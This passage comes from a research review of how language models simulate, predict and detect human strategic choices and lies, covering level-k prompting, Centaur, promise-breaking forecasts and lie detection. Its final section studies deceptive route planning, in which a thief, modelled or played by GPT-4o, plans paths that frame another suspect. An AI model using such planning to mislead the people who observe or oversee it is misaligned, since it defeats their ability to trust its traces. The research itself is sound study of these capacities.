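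The mixture reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' choices and the students' from 2.7 to 0.3. This reduction alone is weak evidence, since Manning and Horton had chosen the weights to fit the students' choices. They therefore kept the weights fixed and had the agents play the two other versions of the game, whose human results they had not used in the fitting. In the version with a flat charge for any request below 20, the divergence was 0.15, compared with 0.93 for unguided GPT-4o. In the cycle version, it was 0.28, compared with 0.95.

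### Why prompts without a theory failed

Manning and Horton repeated the procedure with three sets of instructions unrelated to strategic reasoning. They named 20 historical figures in one set and the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types in another, and in the third they told each agent to always pick one particular number.

The best mixture of historical figures was 89 percent Julius Caesar and 10 percent Confucius. Among the personality types, ENFP received all the weight. Even in the game used for fitting, neither set came close to matching the students' answers, with divergences of 2.16 and 2.36. The identity of a historical figure like Caesar has no clear connection to how many steps ahead a player thinks, and a mixture can't produce answers that none of its members gives.

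The agents that always picked one number, by contrast, reproduced the students' choices perfectly, for a divergence of zero, because 32 percent of them picked 17, 30 percent picked 18 and so on. But they kept picking the same numbers when the rules changed and the students' choices shifted. All three sets of agents predicted both of the other versions worse than unguided GPT-4o did.

An instruction transfers to new games only if the answers it produces change with the rules in the same way people's answers do. "Think two steps ahead" can do this because the language model works out from the rules what two steps ahead means. With a purely mathematical level-k model, a researcher has to specify the starting point for each new game, and 20 is an obvious choice only in games like this one.

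### Predicting games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton then tested the agents on four new games. Three were the 11–20 game and its two variants, changed to use a range of 1 to 10 and points instead of shekels. The fourth used a range of 1 to 7. They preregistered the design (publicly recorded it in advance) and ran the agents before collecting any human answers. The human players were 955 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. The guided agents' divergence from these players was 53 to 73 percent lower than unguided GPT-4o's.

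In two of the games, the agents predicted the Prolific players' choices better than the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students did. In the basic game, the most common choice on Prolific was 8, whereas the students' most common choice, 17, corresponds to 7. The two groups differ in many ways, but the Prolific players also had less to gain from undercutting, because the bonus was 10 points instead of 20 and each step down still meant giving up one point.

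These games are similar to the one used for fitting. For a harder test, Manning and Horton varied six features: the lowest and highest permitted numbers, the size of the bonus, the guaranteed points for each number, the rule for winning the bonus, and the gap between the players' numbers that some of those rules use. The 11 bonus rules include undercutting the other player, matching them, choosing a different number from theirs, and making the two numbers add up to an odd total. In one game, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that number minus two in points, and each get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. The features combine into 883,320 games.

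Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After preregistered exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, about three people per game. The agents used the same instructions and weights that Manning and Horton had chosen months earlier. The table compares the typical probabilities that the guided agents and other predictions gave to people's actual choices.

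| Compared with | Probability ratio in favor of guided agents | Games in which guided agents predicted better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-4o | 1.54 | 71.5 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62.2 |
| All options equally likely | 1.22 | – |

The last row compares the guided agents with blind guessing, which gives every option the same probability. The guided agents beat blind guessing by a factor of 1.22 and unguided GPT-4o by 1.54, so unguided GPT-4o did worse than blind guessing. The equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model did too, and all three gave people's choices roughly 10 to 20 percent less probability than blind guessing did.

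This is partly because the score penalizes confident mistakes. If the prediction in a game with ten options is that everybody will pick the same number, Manning and Horton's smoothing gives that number a probability of 82 percent and each of the others 2 percent. Blind guessing gives every number 10 percent. The prediction must be right about 43 percent of the time to score as well as blind guessing. More than half of the equilibria in this test predicted a single number, and such equilibria are rarely that accurate.

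The guided agents captured part of how people play, but they are still far from accurately predicting choices in a new game. The option they ranked most likely was the person's actual choice 24 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. The actual choice was among their top three options 53 percent of the time.

Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Manning and Horton added the cognitive hierarchy model after readers suggested it, and it was not in their preregistered plan. They used Camerer and colleagues' default of 1.5 thinking steps and acknowledge that another value might have predicted these games better. The equilibrium comparison depends on a rule for choosing among equilibria when a game has several, and one game has 10,051 symmetric equilibria.

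The large test also lacked a control group of agents with varied instructions but no theory. Because spreading predictions out tends to improve the score, some of the advantage over unguided GPT-4o may come from the variety of the instructions rather than their content. Variety can't explain the whole advantage, since the guided agents also beat the most spread-out prediction possible.

### What the random sample guarantees

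Researchers who choose their own test games can unintentionally pick ones that suit their method. Drawing the games at random from a fixed list of 883,320 removes that problem. The average result in the sample then estimates the average over the whole list, with a margin of error.

Three players per game are enough for this because the goal is an average over games, not an accurate picture of any one of them. Let D be the guided agents' advantage in a game, measured as a difference in log-probability. With n games and m players in each, the variance of the estimated average is

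[variance of D between games + (variance between players)/m] / n.

Adding games shrinks both terms, whereas adding players to each game shrinks only the second.

The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular game. For example, the agents had a statistically clear advantage over blind guessing under only 7 of the 11 bonus rules. The guarantee also doesn't cover other language models or games outside the list, such as auctions or poker. Manning and Horton made a small error in drawing the games, which left some kinds slightly over-represented, but the results were similar across kinds.

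They tried the same approach on games about sharing money, describing the agents with numerical ratings for traits such as selfishness and dislike of inequality. In the six games used for fitting, the average error in the predicted share of people choosing an option fell from 42 to 20 percentage points. In eight new three-player games, it fell only from 25.9 to 20.6 points. Fitting seems to help less the more a new game differs from those used for fitting.

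Manning and Horton disclose that both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes the simulation software they used, and that Horton is an economic advisor to Anthropic. The agents ran on an OpenAI model. Preregistration leaves little room for these interests to affect the main comparisons, but it doesn't cover the later comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model.

### When players must learn from what others did

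Level-k instructions tell a model how many steps ahead to think. In many situations, people also have to infer what someone else knows from that person's actions. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, tested this kind of inference with a queueing experiment that Kremer and Debo had run with students.

Four people decide one after another whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each starts with $4. Waiting costs $1 per period, and a buyer waits one period plus one more for every earlier buyer. In one condition, nobody knows what the product is worth. In the other, each person has a 50 percent chance of knowing, so a queue suggests that somebody who knew the value chose to buy, and an empty queue suggests that the product may be worth nothing.

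If p is the probability that the product is good and w is the wait, buying pays on average when 3.5p is greater than w. So p must be above 29 percent for a wait of one period (an empty queue), 57 percent for two and 86 percent for three. A buyer who always puts p at 50 percent will buy only when the queue is empty. GPT-4o did exactly this in both conditions. Its arithmetic was right, but it never changed p in response to the queue. The students bought less often from an empty queue when some of the others were informed, and longer waits deterred them less in that condition.

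Kong and colleagues then added a description of both experimental conditions. GPT-4o bought less often from an empty queue when others might be informed, but its written reasoning showed general caution about being uninformed rather than an inference from the queue. It still never bought after a longer wait. It reproduced both of the students' patterns only after a further instruction to start with a belief, consider what the visible cue suggests and update the belief.

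That instruction comes close to describing the behavior the original experiment was designed to detect. It doesn't state that a queue is good news, so GPT-4o had to infer that. But a researcher who didn't already know that people learn from queues would have had no reason to include the instruction, and without it the simulation would have given the wrong answer. Kong and colleagues found a similar overall pattern with three newer models, including GPT-5, and in a crowdfunding game. They conclude that better reasoning can reduce the need for guidance on how to think, but that models still need a full description of the situation.

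### Centaur: training on ten million choices

With fine-tuning, researchers might not need to know in advance how people reason. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with one participant's whole session in each document. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

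Centaur is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose original weights were left unchanged. Where a layer multiplies its input X by a fixed weight matrix W, Centaur adds a small correction, making the output XW + αXL₁L₂, where α sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusted only L₁ and L₂, which together amount to 0.15 percent of the model's size. It optimized only predictions of the participants' choices, not of the surrounding instructions, and took about five days on a single graphics chip.

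Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. One was a familiar task with flying carpets in place of spaceships. In another, participants learned by trial and error which of three options gave the highest rewards. The table shows the typical probability given to each human choice, converted from their log-likelihood scores.

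| Test | Centaur (%) | Llama (%) | Specialized psychological model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| Familiar task, new story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| New task with three options | 66 | 54 | 38 |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The comparison favors Centaur in one respect, because it could use each participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person's habits, while the specialized models used the same settings for every participant.

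Little of this evidence concerns strategy. Psych-101 deals mostly with learning and individual decisions, and Binz and colleagues say they want to add economic games later. In the most relevant test, Centaur took the role of participants in a study who had predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial agent in four economic games. It predicted people correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial agent 35 percent. The original participants had also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

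Centaur did poorly in the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues tested the 2024 version and found that its requests were varied but still unlike the students'.

### Does Centaur understand the task?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) suspected that Centaur was using statistical shortcuts. They altered the text of the four tasks on which it had matched people best in three ways. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

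Centaur still predicted people better than the specialized psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information that the changes removed.

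The order to answer J is a less decisive test than it seems, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which included other keys. A forecaster reading that record should conclude that the person is ignoring the order and predict accordingly, while a simulated player should obey. Centaur's behavior in this condition is therefore a serious fault if researchers want to use it as a stand-in for participants, but not if they want to predict a participant's next choice.

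The result with only the key presses is harder to dismiss. People tend to repeat or alternate their answers, and on two tasks, predicting from those habits alone was enough to outperform models designed for the task. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model understands what people are trying to do. This may also help explain the failure in the 11–20 game, where each person chooses once and leaves no earlier behavior to learn from.

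Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions about these findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Their best defense is in the original paper, where Centaur predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. But Ding told Live Science that overfitting can go unnoticed when the training and test data contain the same shortcuts. A habit of repeating answers could well appear in both. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, thought four tasks were too few to refute the wider project but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

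Other critics question what a match with human behavior can show. In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reported objections that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and react faster than any person can. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that similar choices imply similar mental processes. That objection matters more for a theory of the mind than for prediction, although a model that reaches human answers through a different process is more likely to fail when the situation changes.

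*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Musslick, Namazova and colleagues, 2025) separately evaluates how well Centaur predicts choices and how well it generates them. In most of Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur predicted a real person's next choice after reading that person's choices up to that point. When Centaur simulates a player, it continues from its own earlier choices, so small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way on three tasks, with encouraging results. In one, where players repeatedly choose between two uncertain options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

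### A network built only for games

Other kinds of models can also learn from human choices. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. In each game, two players choose at the same time and a table of payoffs determines what they earn. The dataset has nearly 40 decisions per game, compared with about three in Manning and Horton's large test, so it shows much more clearly how people play each game.

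Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on these choices and found regularities that existing theories of strategic behavior miss. They then used what the network had learned to build an interpretable behavioral model that predicted choices almost as well as the network did. This model gives an explanation that other researchers can test, whereas it is much harder to find out why Centaur's predictions are good.

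Purpose-built networks handle only a narrow range of games. A network that takes a table of payoffs as input can't process a game described in words, and Manning and Horton point out that it would need retraining whenever a game introduced a new kind of rule. They left such a network out of their comparison because they had no large set of human choices to train it on, but their experiment has since produced more than 4,000. A network trained on the choices from some of those games and tested on the rest would be a stronger baseline to compare the guided agents against than an equilibrium that predicts worse than random guessing.

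## Models forecasting what particular people will do

In a forecasting task, the model reads about a game that other people played and predicts what one of them did next. Unlike a simulated player's choice, this prediction directly shows what the model expected someone else to do, and researchers can score it as right or wrong. They can also give people the same task, so the human baseline is how well people predict each other.

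### Promises before a game

In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann (2026) asked GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August 2025, and human forecasters to predict what players would do in three standard laboratory games. Both read the same transcripts of messages that players wrote before making their choices, and the human forecasters were paid for accuracy. The games differed in how far the players' interests agreed and in how they could communicate. Each game was one-shot, so the forecasters had no record of the players' past behavior.

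GPT-5 consistently beat the human forecasters, and it did best when the players' interests aligned and both could write messages. But almost all of its lead came from forecasts about players who went on to cooperate. Both GPT-5 and the human forecasters struggled to predict defection.

Players who promise to cooperate and then defect are the most important cases for studying deception. They have either lied or changed their minds, and a forecaster has to doubt their messages to predict the defection, whereas taking messages at face value is enough to predict the players who keep their promises. Missing a defector is usually also the worse mistake, because a player who cooperates with a defector tends to earn the least.

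Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose 80 of 100 players cooperate. A forecaster who always predicts cooperation is right about 80 players but identifies no defectors. A second forecaster, who identifies half of the 20 defectors but wrongly predicts that a fifth of the cooperators will defect, is right about 74 players, even though only this forecaster helps detect false promises.

Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the messages contain information that people fail to use. Greater trust alone could also have raised GPT-5's score on cooperators, but it would have lowered its accuracy on defectors, who contributed little to the gap. The wording of a promise is one possible source of this information. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a high-stakes television game show in which contestants who made conditional or implicit promises cooperated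 less than those who made explicit ones.

In Chen and Houser's *Promises and lies* (2016), observers read handwritten messages from a three-person trust game and predicted how the senders would behave. The observers could tell promises from empty talk, and they put more trust in promises and in longer messages. But they overestimated how often people keep promises and could not reliably tell which ones the senders would break.

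### Weighing a promise against a track record

When a game is repeated, a forecaster can check a player's promise against what they did before. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played five six-round games against versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with five different personalities. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator nothing. The students could talk to their opponent before every round.

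Eight open models with 9 to 36 billion parameters then forecast each student's choices, with their reasoning turned off. In the rounds that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, 96 percent of the students' stated decisions were promises to cooperate, and the students broke 28 percent of those promises. Nearly half of all defections came right after a promise to cooperate.

The table shows how accurate the forecasts were in the 646 rounds where a student stated a decision, first when the models had only the earlier choices in that game and then when they also had the conversation before the round.

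| Rounds | Earlier choices only (%) | With the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 646 | 73 | 74 |
| 470 in which the student kept their word | 76 | 95 |
| 176 in which the student broke it | 65 | 17 |

Seeing the conversation hardly changed the models' overall accuracy, but it made them much worse at predicting the rounds in which the students misled their opponents. A forecaster who believed every statement and ignored everything else would have been right in 470 of the 646 rounds, or 73 percent. The models did barely better when they saw the conversation.

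Ignoring what people say would also be a mistake. In 53 rounds, students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, such as cooperating after having only defected. They kept their word 40 percent of the time. The models put the chance of this at 13 percent when given only the earlier choices, and at 69 percent when also given the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a single sentence could change the predictions, by adding a made-up announcement to rounds in which the student had not made one. Accuracy rose from 75 to 98 percent when the announcement matched what the student did, and fell to 8 percent when it didn't.

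Zhang and colleagues corrected much of the models' excess trust by adding to the prompt a list of what the student had said in each earlier round beside what the student then did. For the 53 out-of-character announcements, the average forecast fell from 69 to 40 percent, which matches how often the students kept their word. For students who had already broken their word in that game, predicted cooperation fell from 60 to 40 percent, but these students actually cooperated only 29 percent of the time. Adding the earlier conversations without the list lowered this second forecast only to 49 percent, even though the prompt then contained both the old promises and the choices that broke them.

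Larger models with reasoning turned on might line it up themselves. These results therefore show a weakness in fairly small models that answer without reasoning first, and are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The forecasts also underestimated how much the students' behavior depended on their opponent. Students cooperated in 70.6 percent of rounds with the agreeable opponent and 54.5 percent with the extraverted one, but the models predicted 64.5 and 63.1 percent, even when they had all the earlier choices and conversations. The errors again mostly canceled out in the average over all five opponents, which was only 0.1 percentage points too low.

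All the opponents were language models, and people might lie more readily to a machine. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people broke about a quarter of their promises to each other, and one in which people broke more than half of their agreements with language models. The students' rate of 28 percent is close to the rate between people, so in this respect at least they behaved much as people do with each other.

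### Working out what motivates a player

A person's track record is most useful when it reveals a motive, because a motive can predict behavior in new situations. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used two games from cognitive science to test how well several open and commercial models do this.

In the Social Prediction Game, an observer follows one player through a series of two-player games with changing payoffs and predicts whether the player will cooperate in each. The games are of the same four types that the visitors to the Barcelona festival played. Imagine a greedy player, who always goes for the highest possible payoff, and a risk-averse one, who always avoids the lowest:

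| Game | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Stag hunt | Cooperates | Defects |
| Snowdrift game | Defects | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Defects |

Each of them cooperates in two of the four games, so an observer could not tell them apart just by counting how often they cooperated, but could predict all four choices by working out each one's motive.

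The Inspection Game has two players, such as an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can pay for an inspection or skip it. The employer wants to inspect only if the employee is shirking, and the employee wants to shirk only if no inspection is coming. Each player therefore gains from predicting the other and from being hard to predict. Shrestha and colleagues used the game to test whether a model could apply what it had learned about a player to a new situation.

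In the Social Prediction Game, the best models predicted the player's choices almost as accurately as people did. People used the player's motives to predict, but the models did not pick up the patterns in the player's choices, and their accuracy did not improve over the rounds. In the Inspection Game, the models failed to recognize the player's motives or to apply what they had seen of the same player.

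A forecaster that knows how people in general respond to different payoffs can be accurate from the start without learning anything about the individual. These models may have done this. If so, their near-human scores are evidence that they can predict a typical player, and because they didn't improve, they probably weren't tailoring their predictions to the individual player.

By contrast, earlier choices were very informative in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the payoffs never changed and a model could do well by expecting people to repeat themselves. Given one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student defected, forecasts based on the students' earlier decisions gave the cooperative round the higher chance of cooperation 80 percent of the time. In the Social Prediction Game, the payoffs vary, so the same player may cooperate in one round and defect in the next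 for the same reason.

Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the 20 models that Huang and colleagues tested at predicting individuals from their earlier choices. Anthropic released it in July 2026, the same month that Shrestha and colleagues published their study.

### Truth bias, lie bias and base rates

Researchers also ask models to judge whether a recorded statement is true. Unlike forecasting an action, this involves a fact that is already settled, but both tasks test how readily a model accepts what people say.

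Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are, and researchers measure it as the share of statements that a judge calls true. Lie bias is the opposite tendency. The base rate is the share of statements that are lies. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people have a truth bias because most communication is honest, so believing others is usually right and takes less effort than doubting them.

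Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people judged 59 to 64 percent of statements true and were right about 50 to 53 percent of the time. Early chatbots, including GPT-4, judged 67 to 99 percent of them true.

The bias can also reverse. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged recordings of people. When people talked about their feelings toward friends, the model called 71.7 percent of the statements true and was right 57.7 percent of the time, its highest accuracy. When students denied having cheated, it called more than three quarters of them liars. Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

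TUN's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI in Detecting Human Deception* reports that the model identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths. On its own, the first figure looks excellent. Overall accuracy depends on both figures and on the base rate b:

accuracy = b × (accuracy on lies) + (1 − b) × (accuracy on truths).

The table applies this to three hypothetical sets of 100 statements and adds a judge who believes everybody.

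| Lies among 100 statements | Lie-biased judge: overall accuracy (%) | Lie-biased judge: accusations that are correct (%) | Judge who believes everybody: overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 52 | 50 |
| 25 | 36 | 26 | 75 |
| 10 | 26 | 11 | 90 |

If 10 of 100 statements are lies, the lie-biased judge catches about 9 of them but also labels 72 of the 90 honest statements as lies. Only 11 percent of its accusations are correct, barely more than the 10 percent expected from accusing at random. Believing every statement would give 90 percent accuracy but catch no lies.

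This problem is especially serious outside the laboratory, where most people tell the truth. Gemini did worse than chance on interviews that people judged correctly more than 70 percent of the time. Markowitz and Levine found that its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent when the proportion of lies was realistic.

### Can better models or methods detect lies?

A year later, in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models released between 2024 and 2026: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 written or transcribed statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. Each prompt included the core principles of one of seven theories of deception. Half the time, a search program also supplied passages from academic works on that theory, chosen to suit the statement.

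The models were right in 54.6 percent of 39,200 judgments, about as often as people usually are. The added passages made no difference to accuracy, but both halves of the experiment used prompts that described the theories, so this result does not show that the theories had no effect. Across the seven theories, average accuracy ranged only from 50.9 to 58.8 percent, but the share of statements that the models called true ranged from 32 to 88 percent.

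The verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check, produced the lowest share, and Levine's own truth-default theory produced the highest. Levine took no part in building the system or analyzing the results. The theories mostly changed how often the models judged people to be lying, and did little to improve how well they distinguished liars from honest people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge people honest.

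Programs trained on labeled examples of lies and truths do better. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results from 3,653 such programs and other text-based lie detectors and estimated that they average 74.4 percent accuracy when half the statements are lies. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people can reach about 70 percent if they use structured methods, such as scoring how detailed a statement is or interviewing the speaker strategically.

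Some of the programs' advantage comes from learning features specific to one dataset. Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy drops by about 5 percentage points when researchers test a program on a dataset it wasn't trained on. They suggest that verbal lie detection has a maximum accuracy of about 70 to 75 percent, and they found that large language models did no better than simpler statistical methods. But only 12 of the reports in their analysis used large language models, so it is weak evidence about what the newest ones can do.

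These scores also depend on how researchers decide which statements count as lies. Only about one in eight of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used fully verifiable statements. Researchers often infer from a court's decision whether testimony was deceptive, so a model can score well by predicting verdicts, including wrongful ones. Markowitz and Levine describe a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which GPT-4o was nearly 80 percent accurate on recordings of real trials but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

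The opinions about friends come from a database with more reliable labels. For it, 80 people each talked about someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once falsely. The blogger Philosophy bear reported in *Lie detection and language models* (August 2026) that a current language model reached up to 94 percent accuracy on these statements when given enough information.

That is far above the supposed ceiling, so the low scores in earlier studies show only that models did badly when they had to judge a single statement with no examples, not that words contain too little information to give a liar away. It is much less certain how far the 94 percent result extends to other lies. The speakers were asked to invent feelings about a real acquaintance, whereas a student who cheated only has to deny it. People who lie to allies in the board game Diplomacy, or plant evidence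 to mislead a detective, differ from the speakers in choosing when and how to deceive.

### From a forecast to a move

A model that can predict another player's choices can still play poorly. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated between two options, although it could predict the partner's choices when asked. It coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. A researcher who had seen only its moves would have underestimated how well it could predict the other player.

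*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that the same prompting method raised newer models' average earnings in the Inspection Game. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's, and neither did GPT-4.1's when it made a prediction first.

Simulated play can also improve forecasts. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction programs trained on choices language models made in persuasion games, where one player uses messages to influence the other's decision. These programs predicted human choices well, and better than programs trained on human data. Simulated players can therefore help train a forecaster even where their choices would be a poor substitute for human data.

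In all the forecasting and lie detection studies, however, the people had already acted before the model gave its answer, so they could not change their moves as a bluffer can when he knows someone is trying to predict them. The models also only had to choose among answers such as "cooperate" or "defect" and "true" or "false". They did not have to work out which false promise another person would believe, which is a much larger task than recognizing a false promise in a transcript.

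## Deceptive planning in spatial tasks

People can deceive without saying anything, by controlling what others see. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this using a scenario in which one of two suspects walks to the kitchen, steals a snack from the fridge and carries it back to their room, dropping crumbs on the way. Whoever finds the crumbs has to work out which suspect took the snack. A thief who thinks ahead can return by a route that leaves crumbs where the other suspect would have walked.

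To do this, the thief has to predict what someone else will conclude from evidence that doesn't exist yet, and then find a route likely to produce that evidence.

### Inverse planning

In inverse planning, an observer sees an action, or a trace of one, and infers which goals and beliefs would have led a reasonably rational person to act that way. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out an action, as when someone who wants a snack works out a route to the fridge. Psychologists use inverse planning as a theory of how people understand each other, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines it with language models.

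A detective who finds a crumb can apply Bayes' rule:

P(suspect | crumb) ∝ P(crumb | suspect) × P(suspect).

If both suspects seemed equally likely beforehand, the detective should blame the one whose probable routes cross that spot more often.

Teo and colleagues built a model that repeats this reasoning in levels, as level-k theory does. A trusting detective assumes that both suspects take short routes. A deceptive thief plans a route with that trusting detective in mind. A suspicious detective assumes that both suspects plan the way the deceptive thief does. The thief's cost for a route is

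C = w·length + (1 − w)·chance of accusation,

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the thief cares about a short walk compared with avoiding blame. Cheaper routes are more likely, with a probability proportional to exp(−C/τ), and a higher τ makes the choice more random.

In a small example, a corridor of 12 tiles forms a ring. The fridge is on one tile, Ann's door is three steps to the left and Ben's is three steps to the right. Ann has taken the snack and can go straight home or take the long way, past Ben's door. A crumb is equally likely to fall on any tile of her route. The trusting detective blames Ann for a crumb on the three tiles on her side and Ben for one on the three tiles on his. A crumb at the fridge or on the far side of the ring leaves the odds even.

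| Ann's route home | Tiles | Average chance that the detective blames Ann | Cost when w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | (0.5 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 87.5% | 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.875 = 0.33 |
| Past Ben's door | 10 | (0.5 + 3 × 0 + 5 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 40% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.30 |

Teo and colleagues rescale lengths to run from 0 to 1, so 40 tiles counts as a length of 1. Ann slightly prefers the long way and takes it 68 percent of the time when τ is 0.05. If she cared more about a short walk, with w above 0.76, she would prefer the direct route.

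Suppose a suspicious detective finds a crumb right next to the fridge, on Ben's side. If Ben is the thief, he goes straight home 32 percent of the time and drops the crumb on that tile in a quarter of those cases, for a probability of 8.0 percent. If Ann is the thief, she goes past Ben's door 68 percent of the time and drops it there in a tenth of those cases, for a probability of 6.8 percent. The suspicious detective should put the chance that Ben did it at only 54 percent, whereas the trusting detective is certain of it. Crumbs carry much less information when suspects plan deceptively.

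### The routes people drew

In the first experiment, 100 people recruited through Prolific drew routes for both suspects in nine apartment layouts. Teo and colleagues asked half of them to fetch a snack and the other half to steal one from a third roommate without leaving obvious evidence. They warned the second group that crumbs would fall at unknown points on the way back.

The thieves' return routes were 2.15 tiles longer on average than those of the people fetching a snack (95 percent interval 1.36 to 2.95). The two groups' routes to the fridge were about the same length, and detours on that leg could not have helped the thieves because no crumbs could fall.

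The recursive model also took longer return routes when stealing, but it exaggerated the effect, adding 4.50 tiles. Teo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same pictures and similar instructions, and asked it for a route 50 times in each situation. Its return routes were 0.16 tiles shorter when stealing (interval −0.48 to 0.18), which is not a detectable difference. It tended to take the shortest route in both situations.

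Where the thieves went matters as well as how far they walked, because someone could take a longer route without imagining a detective. Many of the thieves wandered around the kitchen, which they could have done just to scatter the crumbs, without thinking about where the other suspect would walk.

Teo and colleagues compared locations with Earth Mover's Distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Huang and colleagues used for choices in games. Here it is the smallest average distance that the model's visits to tiles would have to move to match people's:

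EMD = the minimum of Σ f(i,j)·d(i,j),

where f(i,j) is the share of visits moved from tile i to tile j and d(i,j) is how far apart the two tiles are. Suppose people walk along one row of tiles and a model walks along the next row. The two routes have no tile in common, so Jensen–Shannon divergence gives its worst possible score, the same as if the model had walked at the other end of the apartment. Earth Mover's Distance is only one tile in the first case and much larger in the second.

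The recursive model's routes were 0.37 closer to people's than GPT-4o's were on this measure (interval 0.10 to 0.65), and 0.93 closer than random routes were, so GPT-4o's routes were closer to people's than random ones. The comparison with GPT-4o favors the recursive model because Teo and colleagues chose its w and τ to minimize this distance to the same people's routes, but didn't fit GPT-4o.

### Illegal routes and missing detours

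Only 28 percent of GPT-4o's answers were valid routes. Sixty-five percent broke the rules, for example by going through walls, and the remaining 7 percent were refusals or other answers with no route. Teo and colleagues analyzed only the valid routes.

Excluding GPT-4o's illegal routes makes it hard to tell whether the model failed to plan a deception or planned one and failed to draw it. Longer routes are more likely to hit a wall. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being illegal, a 10-step route has a 60 percent chance of being legal and a 15-step route has a 46 percent chance. The exclusions could therefore have removed a larger share of detours than of direct routes, and GPT-4o may have attempted more deception than the remaining routes suggest. It would help to check whether the rejected routes were longer when GPT-4o was stealing, to let the model choose from a menu of legal routes,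 or to ask it where the crumbs should fall.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with a newer model, but *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) provides evidence about the drawing part. In that study, models had to find the shortest route to a treasure from pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, solved 96 of 100, but only 15 with its reasoning stage turned off, and GPT-4o lacks that stage.

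Other recent models did much worse, mostly because they misread the picture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 percent of the mazes from images but 90 percent when Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct grid as text. Misreading the picture probably wasn't GPT-4o's only problem, since Teo and colleagues had also given it a written list of the positions and sizes of the walls and furniture, though it still had to work out from that list which tiles were blocked.

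Less tidy scenes are harder for models. *NaviTrace* (2025) tests models on drawing navigation routes on images. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than human experts even when given the destination.

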